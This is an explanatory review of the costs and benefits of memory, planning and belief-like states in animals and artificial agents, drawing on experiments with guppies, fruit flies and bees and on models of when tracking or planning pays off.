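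Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for brain size itself, selecting three lines for large brains relative to body size and three for small ones. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* reports that they could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first and then kept the offspring of parents with the largest or smallest brains for their body size. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size. By the fifth generation, they differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

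Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that large-brained females did better than small-brained females in a learning task. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, as expected if brain tissue competes with other uses of food.

The costs are easier to interpret than the learning scores. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the task showed better learning in larger brains, and Kotrschal and colleagues replied in their 2013 article. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, then found that large-brained males learned a maze faster when it led to a female. But brain size did not predict learning strategies in a later test of 96 females where the rewarded choice kept reversing. A larger brain seems to help with some tasks, but it is too general to say that selection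 made the fish "better at learning".

### The price of a lasting memory

Storing information uses resources even in an animal that already has the ability to learn. In a 2004 experiment, Mery and Kawecki used quinine to train flies to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next, for 24 days. The flies came from five lines selected for better learning and five unselected lines. Other flies from the same lines were given the same fruit without quinine. From about the twelfth day, trained flies from the selected lines laid fewer eggs than untrained flies from those lines, and the gap widened over time. Training had no such effect on the unselected lines, which showed no detectable learning.

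The decline was statistically clear in only two of the five better-learning lines, and lost energy may not explain it. After learning to avoid each fruit in turn, the flies may have come to treat both fruits as unsuitable and held back their eggs.

Fruit flies offer a better comparison because they have two forms of lasting memory. Long-term memory requires the fly to make new proteins, while the less stable anaesthesia-resistant memory does not. Training with rests between lessons produces long-term memory, while training without rests produces only anaesthesia-resistant memory. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2005) trained flies in both ways and then deprived them of food and water. Flies with long-term memories died about 4 hours (19%) earlier than controls, according to a news report by Fagan (2005). Flies with anaesthesia-resistant memories lived as long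 as controls, so training alone did not shorten the flies' lives.

Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023), in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, converted the lost hours into energy. A fly uses about 7 microwatts, so losing 4.5 hours of life corresponds to about 0.11 joules, with an uncertainty almost as large as the estimate. Flies also drink more sugar after this kind of training, and the extra intake gives a lower estimate of about 0.02 joules of usable energy.

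Girard and colleagues guess that the memory contains about ten bits, which would mean the fly uses roughly 0.01 joules per bit. A solid-state drive uses about 20 million times less energy to write a bit. Known chemical changes at the synapses would account for only a tiny part of the energy the fly uses, so it is unclear where the rest goes.

Hungry flies save some of this energy. In *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, Plaçais and Preat trained flies to associate an odour with electric shocks, using the spaced lessons that normally produce long-term memory. A drug that blocks protein synthesis impaired the memory of fed flies but not that of flies starved for 21 hours beforehand, so the starved flies had evidently formed a kind of memory that takes less energy. In the starved flies, two pairs of dopamine neurons that normally trigger long-term memory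 had also stopped their slow, regular bursts of activity.

The researchers then engineered flies in which warmth activated these neurons and one other pair. Warming starved flies for a minute after each lesson restored their long-term memory but shortened their survival by about 30%. Activating the neurons did not shorten survival when the flies had no lessons or received the odours and shocks separately. These controls strongly suggest that forming the memory shortened survival.

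The shutdown is selective, since starved flies still readily form long-term memories of an odour that leads to sugar, perhaps because finding food replaces the energy the memory uses. Flies can also switch fuels. In *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory*, starved flies given repeated training without breaks could still remember it a day later, but only if their neurons could burn ketone bodies, which supporting cells in the brain supply. Mammals may save energy in another way, since the neocortex processes information less precisely when food is scarce, according to *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*.

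Evidence from honeybees is less clear. In *No detectable evidence for metabolic costs of long-term memory formation in honeybees*, Watrobska, Codd and colleagues (2026) taught bees to associate an odour with sugar and measured how much they drank over the next 20 hours. Among the 58 bees that lasted the full period, learners drank 1.3 times as much sugar solution as controls. But the controls in this experiment had never entered the apparatus or smelled the odours, so the difference could come from those experiences rather than from memory.

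A second experiment included bees that received the odour and the sugar separately. The researchers measured carbon dioxide from groups of five bees and found no significant effect of learning on metabolic rate. This is weak evidence that learning had no effect, because in one analysis it raised the change in carbon dioxide output by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 19.3. Differences between individual bees could easily have hidden a real increase.

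### How planning grows

An agent with a stored response looks up one entry and acts, while an agent that plans exhaustively compares every sequence of actions open to it. If it has *b* actions at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, that means comparing *bᵈ* sequences.

| Steps ahead | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |
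| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.2 billion billion |

If evaluating each sequence of actions took a thousandth of a second, an agent with four possible actions at each step would need more than 17 minutes to plan ten steps and about 70 minutes to plan eleven. Evaluating a thousand sequences at once would let it plan only about five steps further in the same time. If the agent were also uncertain which of two outcomes each action would have, it would have to consider eight possibilities at every step, and more than a billion over ten steps.

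The harm a delay does depends on what happens during it. A fox running at 10 metres a second gets a metre closer for every tenth of a second that the rabbit spends choosing. The rabbit can reduce this delay by working out an escape route while it is safe and storing it, but the route may be out of date when the fox arrives.

### Searching less, and what it loses

An agent can save a lot of computation by recognising when different sequences of actions lead to the same situation. Suppose a rabbit can move one square north, south, east or west at each step. Its 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten moves end on only 121 squares. If it keeps only the best route to each square at each step, it needs to examine only 1,540 moves in total.

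This shortcut loses nothing if the rabbit's prospects depend only on its square and the number of moves left. But one route to a square might alert a fox while another doesn't, and a rabbit that treats them as equivalent may keep the more dangerous one. If it distinguishes squares reached quietly from those reached noisily, it avoids this mistake but may have to examine up to twice as many moves.

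Another kind of abstraction groups actions together. If the rabbit chooses between four ready-made routes of five steps each, it can plan ten steps by making two choices, so it has only 16 sequences to consider. But it will miss any plan that involves changing direction partway along a route.

The rabbit could instead look only three steps ahead, comparing 64 sequences, and use a stored estimate of how good each resulting position is. Without the estimate, it might head for 2 units of clover three steps away and miss 10 units six steps away in the other direction. If the estimate is never wrong by more than *e* and the rabbit predicts the first three steps correctly, the plan it chooses will be at most 2*e* worse than the best one. The loss reaches 2*e* when the rabbit overrates the plan it chooses by *e* and underrates the best one by *e*.

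Random sampling takes even less computation. An agent that tries 1,000 of the 1,048,576 sequences at random has only about a 0.1% chance of finding the single best one, but more than a 99.99% chance of finding one in the top 1%. A rabbit looking for good grazing may need nothing better. In a puzzle like Sokoban, where one wrong push can make success impossible, nearly all of even the top 1% of plans may fail. How far an agent can safely cut its search therefore depends on how many of the possible plans are good enough.

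### Whole brains, single states and reflexes

Much of the human brain's 20 watts goes to seeing, moving and keeping the body working, so only part of it can be attributed to having beliefs and desires. *Energetic Constraints* gives a figure of 2.22 billion ATP molecules per second for each neuron in rodent grey matter. At about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per molecule, 10,000 such neurons would use about 2 millionths of a watt, or about a ten-millionth of the human brain's total.

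Even if 10 million neurons held a person's record of the way home, they would use only about 0.01% of the brain's energy. Nobody knows the real number, and this estimate leaves out the perception and learning that keep the record accurate. Still, holding a belief-like state could take very little energy in a brain that already has the machinery to form and use it.

The breeding experiments have a similar limitation. Kotrschal and colleagues changed the size of whole brains, so the smaller guts and fewer offspring result from all the extra tissue, whatever it does. The flies may have learned only to associate an odour with avoidance, in which case the experiments on them show the resources needed for durable learning rather than for belief-like states. In a review of insect research, Burns, Foucaud and Mery question the long-standing assumption that cognitive ability, brain size and energy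 use increase together, and the fast-learning wasps are a good reason to question it.

Reflexes also use energy. A cockroach has to grow the neurons that detect a gust of air and keep them charged even when no toad is striking. A large set of reflexes needs many neural connections, and if an animal learns its responses, it may use energy to learn each one. The rabbit without a shared "fox nearby" state, for example, had about 13 entries to revise instead of one. If a fly had to store 13 separate long-term memories at 0.11 joules each, it would use about 1.4 joules, more than it normally uses in two days. But Girard and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether learning two associations takes twice as much energy as learning one.

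## When the benefits exceed the costs

A fruit fly that shortens its life by four hours to form a lasting memory may still benefit overall if the memory helps it find food or avoid a poison. Whether it does depends on how well the fly would have managed without the memory, which energy measurements cannot show.

### A break-even condition

Suppose a rabbit's surroundings are always in one of two conditions, and each calls for a different response. The right response earns the rabbit 1 unit and the wrong one earns nothing. If the commoner condition holds with probability *p*, a rabbit that always gives the response suited to it earns *p* per decision on average. A rabbit that tracks the condition earns *r* − *c*, where *r* is its chance of being right and *c* is what it spends on each decision. Tracking is therefore better when

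*r* − *c* > *p*.

The rabbit also has to grow the machinery for tracking. If this takes 3 units, *r* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.05, the results are as follows:

| Probability of the commoner condition (*p*) | Fixed response earns | Tracking earns | Gain per decision | Decisions needed to repay 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 60 |
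| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | Never |

A rabbit that makes 30 such decisions in its lifetime should track the condition when *p* is 0.7 but not when it is 0.8, although it benefits more per decision from tracking in both cases. In the last row, the tracking rabbit is right just as often as the rabbit with the fixed response, but does worse because getting the information uses resources.

The numbers are only an illustration. Researchers have measured the costs of brains and memories in joules, eggs and hours of life. To apply the inequality to a real animal, they would have to convert these costs and the benefit of a correct decision into the same unit.

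### When one mistake is worse than the other

Mistakes are seldom equally harmful, and the models in Godfrey-Smith's *Adaptive plasticity*, a chapter of his 1996 book, and Sober's *The adaptive advantage of learning and a priori prejudice* (1994) allow for this. Sober imagines an organism that sees a tiger. The organism can use a cue such as tail-wagging to decide whether the tiger is dangerous, or it can believe that tigers are dangerous regardless of the cue. If being eaten is much worse than running away unnecessarily, the second policy may be better even when most tigers are harmless and the cue is fairly reliable.

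Turner and colleagues add the cost of the sensor. They compare a jellyfish that always swims briskly, which protects it from predators but wastes energy, with one that slows down when it detects no predator. In simplified notation, detecting predators is better when

*F* × *s* − *M* × *m* > *k*.

The terms are as follows:

- *F* is what the jellyfish loses by fleeing needlessly, multiplied by the probability that no predator is there.
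- *M* is what it loses by missing a predator, multiplied by the probability that one is there.
- *s* is its chance of staying put when there is no predator, and *m* is its chance of staying put when there is one.
- *k* is the cost of the sensor.

When both mistakes are equally bad and the sensor is equally accurate in both conditions, this reduces to the simpler inequality.

Suppose *M* is 10 units and *F* is 2, and the jellyfish's touch sensor is right 80% of the time whether or not a predator is there. Then 2 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 is −0.4, so the jellyfish should ignore the sensor even if using it costs nothing. The jellyfish could instead flee at a fainter touch. With the same sensor, it could then miss only 2% of predators, but it would stay put in only 36% of safe moments. The result is 2 × 0.36 − 10 × 0.02, or 0.52, so using the sensor is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Turner and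 colleagues conclude that a suitable bias can make even a poor sensor useful, which matters because the first sensors in a lineage are likely to be poor.

The complexity of the environment is defined as the ratio *F*/*M*, which is 0.2 here. It approaches 1 when the two mistakes matter equally, and 0 when only one of them matters much. Animals that use information spread more easily when complexity is high. Once they have spread, a fall in complexity can have opposite effects, depending on how well the population detects predators. In one simulation, predators become deadlier and the ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.43. Populations that already detect predators well evolve better sensors, because each error now does more harm. In populations that detect them badly, animals that always flee take over.

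Most of this applies to reflexes as much as to beliefs. Turner and colleagues count any acquisition and processing of information as cognition, such as when a comb jelly swims towards glowing plankton. The inequality therefore gives the conditions under which it is worth responding to the world at all. For a belief-like state to be worth having, it must be better than both a fixed response and a reflex.

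### Change within a lifetime and between generations

An animal can gain useful information from its past only if the past helps predict the future. In *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991), the behavioural ecologist David Stephens distinguished two kinds of predictability: how well conditions in one generation predict conditions in the next, and how well an animal's early experience predicts what it will meet later in life. Learning is most useful when predictability is low between generations and high within them.

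Suppose rabbits can graze in a north or a south meadow. If the north meadow is always better, a rabbit that inherits a preference for it gains nothing by learning. But if each meadow is better in half of all lifetimes, and the better one never changes within a lifetime, an inherited preference leads a rabbit to the better meadow only half the time. A rabbit that tries both meadows once can choose the better one for the rest of its life.

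Suppose the north meadow is better on a random 80% of days. A rabbit that always goes north is right 80% of the time. A rabbit that learns from experience, by going wherever the grazing was better yesterday, is right only when two consecutive days match, which happens 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A changeable environment therefore favours learning only if the changes last long enough for the animal to use what it has learned. If the better meadow changes from day to day, the rabbit needs a present cue, such as the smell of clover on the wind, rather than a longer memory.

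*Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) compared simulated foragers that learn about their habitat with foragers that leave each patch of food by a genetically fixed rule. Learning was most valuable where conditions changed, but the foragers learned most efficiently where conditions changed little. Learning can therefore bring little benefit in environments where it is easy.

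*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) reports a selection experiment on fruit flies that tested the two kinds of predictability. Dunlap and Stephens kept replicate populations for 30 generations and used egg-laying choices much like those in Mery and Kawecki's work. They varied how reliably a fly's experience indicated the better choice and how consistently the same choice was better. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it. The experiment is the closest thing to an experimental test of the break-even condition, because the reliability of experience corresponds roughly to *r* and the consistency of the better choice to *p*.

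*Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014) describes a later experiment on which associations flies come to learn easily. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know early in life, Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with colours or odours for dozens of generations. The flies' learning abilities came to reflect how reliable each association had been. Selection can thus favour learning about one kind of cue without favouring learning in general.

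Neither experiment shows that flies evolved belief-like states, since a stronger link between an odour and avoidance could explain the results. Follow-up work is limited because the laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut down during the pandemic, according to its website, Cognition on the Wing. Comparing wild species instead is difficult. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) note in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that such comparisons depend on assumptions about the evolutionary past that researchers often can't check, and that "change" means different things in different models.

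### Schulz's three conditions

A belief-like state saves entries only if an animal reuses it, as the rabbit does when it has several needs. Reuse also helps make up for the resources used to build the machinery. A record of where foxes have been will do so sooner if it contributes to four decisions instead of one, although slower responses would delay this.

Schulz gives three conditions under which relying on representations should be adaptive:

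- The right response depends on more than a few perceptual states.
- The animal can work out the response fairly easily.
- The environment changes fairly often.

Schulz argues that the first two conditions are compatible. A situation with many relevant percepts can still be easy to think about if those percepts indicate only a few important variables. The ape in his example can judge any offer to join a coalition by the coalition's size and the ape's own place in the hierarchy, and it usually has time to do so. An ant that removes corpses fails the first condition, because it needs to detect only one smell. A cockroach facing a striking toad fails the second in practice, because it has no time to work out what to do.

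The third condition needs Stephens's qualification that having fewer entries to revise is no advantage if the world changes again before the animal can act on the revision. The three conditions also cannot show that Schulz is right about *why* belief-like states evolved. As he points out, Sterelny and Millikan emphasise new abilities rather than efficiency, but they expect such states to evolve in much the same environments. Finding belief-like states in apes and jays would therefore fit all three accounts.

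### Where planning beats a stored route

Planning takes more computation than acting on a stored response, so an animal that can do both needs some reason to plan. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated a prey animal that has to cross a grid to safety while a predator hunts it. They varied how many obstacles the grid contained and how far the prey could see.

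Before moving each square, the planning prey simulated its own possible moves and the predator's, examining up to 5,000 states. If all four directions were open, it could look about six moves ahead on a journey of at least fourteen. The habitual prey chose from routes that had worked before, favoring better ones, and followed the chosen route to the end whatever the predator did.

| Terrain | Result | What successful prey did |
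|---|---|---|
| Open | No significant difference | Kept to the edges |
| Patchy, with clusters of obstacles and open ground | Planning prey survived more often | Took varied routes, hid, and lured the predator away |
| Dense | No significant difference | Took much the same few routes each time |

In open and dense terrain, one or two routes were good wherever the predator started, so the prey could store them. In patchy terrain, the best move depended on the predator's current position, and obstacles gave the prey many ways to use that information. Prey that planned also had to see the predator, and when Mugan and MacIver let them see only a few squares ahead in the patchiest terrains, they did no better than prey that relied on habit but could see far.

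They suggest this may help explain why planning evolved on land. Vertebrates that left the water could see about a hundred times as far, and so had more time to choose. They used a measure of how gaps are distributed in real habitats to match their grids to coastal waters, reefs and seagrass, and land. Planning was significantly better than habit only in the grids matched to land. The 2024 review *A short natural history of mental time travels* takes up the same idea and contrasts planning with the very fast escape responses of fish, for which most visible things are already within striking distance.

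The result about terrain is more convincing than the history. Mugan and MacIver mention an exception themselves, groupers and moray eels, which hunt together in water. The simulation also puts habit at a disadvantage, because the habitual prey ignores the predator once it has set off. An ordinary model-free learner could store a different response for each position of the predator. On a small grid that might close much of the gap between habit and planning, though the table of responses would be large. The simulation also favors planning, because the two animals take turns, so the predator never gets closer while the prey thinks, and because the prey starts with a complete map and an accurate model of the predator.

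### A task in which planning earned nothing

Psychologists have studied the same choice in people, mostly with the *two-step task*. A participant first picks one of two options. Each option leads to its own second pair of options 70% of the time and to the other pair 30% of the time. The participant then picks from that pair and may win money, with chances that drift slowly. If a win follows the less common transition, a model-free learner should repeat its first choice, while a planner should switch because the other option is more likely to lead back to where the win occurred. People show a mixture of the two patterns.

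Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated agents that relied on planning to different degrees. The agents that planned more did not earn more, whatever learning rate and amount of randomness Kool and colleagues gave them. They traced this to five features of the task:

- The chances of winning all lay between 25% and 75%, so two options differed by only about 17 percentage points on average.
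- The chances drifted so slowly that a model-free learner could keep up.
- The first choice often led to the wrong place.
- Participants could make up for a poor first choice by picking the better option at the second step.
- A single win or loss carried little information about how good an option was.

Suppose the first choice leads to the intended place 70% of the time, and the best option wins 60% of the time in one place and 50% in the other. Even a participant who knows these odds exactly gains little by planning. The right first choice wins 57% of the time (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%), and the wrong one wins 53%. If the first choice always led to the intended place, the gap would be 10 percentage points instead of 4.

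Kool and colleagues then designed a version of the task in which planning does earn people more, and people planned more. This suggests that people adjust how much they plan according to how much planning earns them, but the new version may also be easier to plan in, because each first choice always has the same result. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* used data from both the original task and a newer version that rewards planning more. The original task still measures whether people plan, but it gives no reason to think that they planned because it benefited them.

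### Deciding when to plan

An agent that can either plan or act from habit, using stored values, needs a way to choose between the two. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, that the brain relies on whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate of value. Early in training, planning makes better use of limited experience, because one observation of how the world works can change the estimated value of many actions. Stored values are unreliable at first but become more accurate with practice, while planning remains subject to the errors and approximations of a long calculation. The brain should therefore shift from planning to habit in a stable task, and back to planning when stored values become uncertain.

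This explains how an agent might choose the more accurate method, but it doesn't save any effort if the agent has to plan in order to find out how uncertain its plan is. Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray took account of time in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011). In their model, an agent plans when

*VPI* > *R* × *τ*.

*VPI*, the value of perfect information, is how much the agent expects its choice to improve if it learns what an action is really worth. *R* is the agent's average rate of reward, and *τ* is the time that planning takes. Multiplying *R* by *τ* gives the reward the agent can expect to miss while it plans.

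Suppose a rabbit has stored a value of 5 units for one path and has learned that another is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. By habit it takes the first path and gets 5. If planning revealed the second path's value, the rabbit would take that path half the time for 7 units and the first path otherwise, for an average of 6, so the information is worth 1 unit. If the rabbit normally earns 2 units a minute and planning takes 12 seconds, the delay loses it 0.4 units and it should plan. If it normally earns 10 units a minute, the delay loses it 2 units and it should take the first path without planning. If the rabbit has learned that the second path is always worth between 3 and 4.5, planning cannot improve its choice.

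Both theories predict that long training will produce habits, but experiments on people have mostly failed to confirm this. Their predictions differ when time becomes more valuable. In Keramati and colleagues' account, a higher rate of reward should make an agent less willing to plan, even if its stored values are no more accurate than before. Kool and colleagues wrote in 2016 that there was still little direct evidence of how people choose between planning and relying on stored values.

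A simple rule for when to plan may be good enough. Mugan and MacIver gave their prey a measure of how well connected each part of the terrain was. The prey followed stored routes in poorly connected areas and planned only when it entered or crossed well-connected ones, where the predator could come from many directions. Its survival did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned, although with a *p*-value of 0.09 a small loss remains possible. Rats may do something similar. When they pause at a difficult junction, activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that represents place, represents locations farther along the possible paths.

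### Planning in artificial agents

Artificial agents allow a more direct test, because researchers can remove planning from an agent without changing the rest. Jessica Hamrick and colleagues did this in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a world model and plans by searching it, on tasks ranging from video games to a small version of Go. Planning helped mainly during training, when it gave the agent better moves to learn from and more useful experience. Shallow searches did as well as more elaborate ones except in the tasks that needed the most reasoning. Planning alone was not enough for the agent to handle unfamiliar situations well.

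In later results, planning at the moment of choice plays a larger role, at least in difficult problems. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied in 2025 had no built-in search, but it formed more accurate plans when it had extra time before moving. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that its o1 language model solved more competition mathematics problems when it spent longer reasoning before answering. Written reasoning need not be a search through a world model, so the o1 result doesn't directly contradict the results on MuZero, and it fits the exception that Hamrick and colleagues found. An agent has more to gain from further computation when a problem is hard enough that trained responses often fail.

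### Is complexity too vague to predict anything?

All these models give conditions under which internal states are worth having, but few of those conditions involve complexity. Sober's 1997 discussion of Godfrey-Smith's book is titled *Is the Mind an Adaptation for Coping with Environmental Complexity?*, and the break-even model gives some reason to doubt that it is. With *p* fixed at 0.7, the environment is equally varied whether a cue is right 90% or 70% of the time, but tracking is worthwhile only in the first case. Whether tracking is worthwhile depends on how varied the environment is, but also on how reliable the cues are and how much harm each mistake does.

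Godfrey-Smith anticipates part of this by requiring stable relations between what an organism can observe and what matters to it. Seth argues that the *law of requisite variety*, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956, can make the thesis more precise. Under this law, only variety in an agent's responses can reduce the variety in what happens to it. If no single response gives any two of ten disturbances the same outcome, an agent with two responses will face at least five different outcomes. It needs ten responses to keep its condition constant.

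This kind of variety can be measured. Seth describes simulations by Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau in which agents lived on grids with flat, random or wave-like distributions of resources. The variety in well-adapted agents' responses came close to the variety in the environment as they sensed it. Seth also used the law to predict where noise would and would not lead to longer memory in agents that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with one another.

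But the agents on the grids relied entirely on look-up tables that matched each sensory reading to a movement. They had the variety that Ashby's law requires without any belief-like states. Complicated behaviour isn't good evidence of such states either. Herbert Simon imagined an ant that turns right when a clump of sand is on its left, and left when one is on its right. Its path across a beach looks intricate to anyone who can't see the clumps, although the ant follows a single rule.

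Different measures of complexity can also give conflicting predictions. Adding obstacles to an empty grid raises Mugan and MacIver's measure of spatial complexity at first, then lowers it as the grid fills up. In Turner and colleagues' model, an environment becomes less complex when its predators become deadlier, even if it contains the same things. The objection is therefore right about the general thesis, which predicts little until somebody specifies what varies and how it affects the organism. The specific versions do make predictions, and some, such as that planning helps in patchy but not dense terrain, are not obvious.

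### Organisms that make their own environments

Complexity in an organism's environment might be a result of what the organism is like rather than a cause of it. A beaver that builds a dam changes the environment that is supposed to explain its abilities. An organism can also affect which features of the world matter to it without changing those features. A field that is all one temperature to a cow may have warm and cold places for a beetle, and an organism that evolves a way to break down a poison no longer has to tell where the poison is.

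According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith concedes that an organism helps determine which patterns in its environment are relevant to it, but bets that those patterns will explain some of its *other* properties. For example, a rabbit's digestion makes the distribution of clover relevant, and the way clover varies may explain the rabbit's memory.

Some robot simulations support the bet. In one of Seth's own models, the experimenter gave robots either reliable or noisy sensors, and the robots had to find their way home. Those with reliable sensors evolved to use one sense, while those with noisy sensors evolved to combine several. With the sensors fixed, their noisiness explained which kind of controller evolved, much as Sterelny's account of robust tracking would predict.

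Other robots show how an organism can avoid needing more complicated control. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff let sensors evolve along with the rest of the robot in a task that required telling triangles from squares, and the sensors that evolved made the task trivial. A burrow may work similarly, since a rabbit underground doesn't need to track the weather or most predators. But the rabbit does have to remember where the burrow is. An organism's effects on its environment can therefore lower or raise the value of belief-like states, and the thesis has to account for each case separately.

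In *Complexity revisited*, a 2017 reply to critics, Godfrey-Smith still sees value in the thesis but thinks it was a mistake to tie it so closely to explaining an organism's internal features by its environment. In one of the papers he was answering, Fred Keijzer and Argyris Arnellos argue that the thesis assumes an animal that can already sense and move as a unit. The need to coordinate a body of many cells may be a better explanation of how such animals originated than a varied environment is.

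### More signalling or more belief?

Bacteria live in an enormous range of environments, so they are useful for studying the effects of complexity. Lyon (2017), in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, uses their signalling systems, the proteins that detect conditions and help the cell adjust to them, as a stand-in for cognition. Microbiologists already accept that bacteria whose genomes encode more signalling proteins generally live in more complex environments. Lyon takes this as support for Godfrey-Smith's thesis, but warns that the number of proteins is not always a reliable guide to how complex a bacterium's behaviour is. She proposes a procedure for finding species whose genomes suggest complex behaviour.

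The correlation is useful only if researchers measure environmental complexity independently of signalling proteins. If they infer that a species has a complex environment because it has many signalling proteins, they can't then use that species to show that complex environments produce those proteins.

Even with independent measurements, more signalling would not necessarily mean more belief-like states. In the most common bacterial systems, a single protein both detects a chemical and switches genes on or off, which is close to a pure detection system. A bacterium with 300 of these systems may cope with a very complex environment through 300 separate responses, as Schulz's reflexive animal does. The evidence from bacteria therefore supports the broad claim that varied surroundings favour more ways of responding. The thesis predicts belief-like states only under further conditions, the most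 important being that the same information is useful for several purposes.

The conditions below differ a good deal in how well researchers have tested them.

| Condition | Why it favours internal states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No single response is right nearly all the time | A fixed response leaves room for improvement | Turner and colleagues' model; reed warblers reject more eggs where cuckoos are common |
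| Experience is a better guide than an inherited preference | Learning then pays for itself | Dunlap and Stephens's selection experiment on flies, which did not test for belief-like states |
| The same information is useful for several needs or actions | One record replaces many links | Counts of entries; suggestive evidence from scrub jays and desert ants |
| The right response changes fairly often, but not too fast to learn | The animal has fewer entries to revise | Schulz's argument; no selection experiment described here varied the number of entries |
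| The value of outcomes changes | The animal can revise a value without relearning each action | Devaluation experiments on rats, which show the ability but not why it evolved |
| Many routes are open and the agent can see far enough to compare them | No stored route suits every case | Mugan and MacIver's simulations, with habits that ignore the predator |
| A better choice is worth more than the time and effort of planning | Planning earns more than it uses | Keramati and colleagues' model; people planned more in Kool and colleagues' task that rewarded it |
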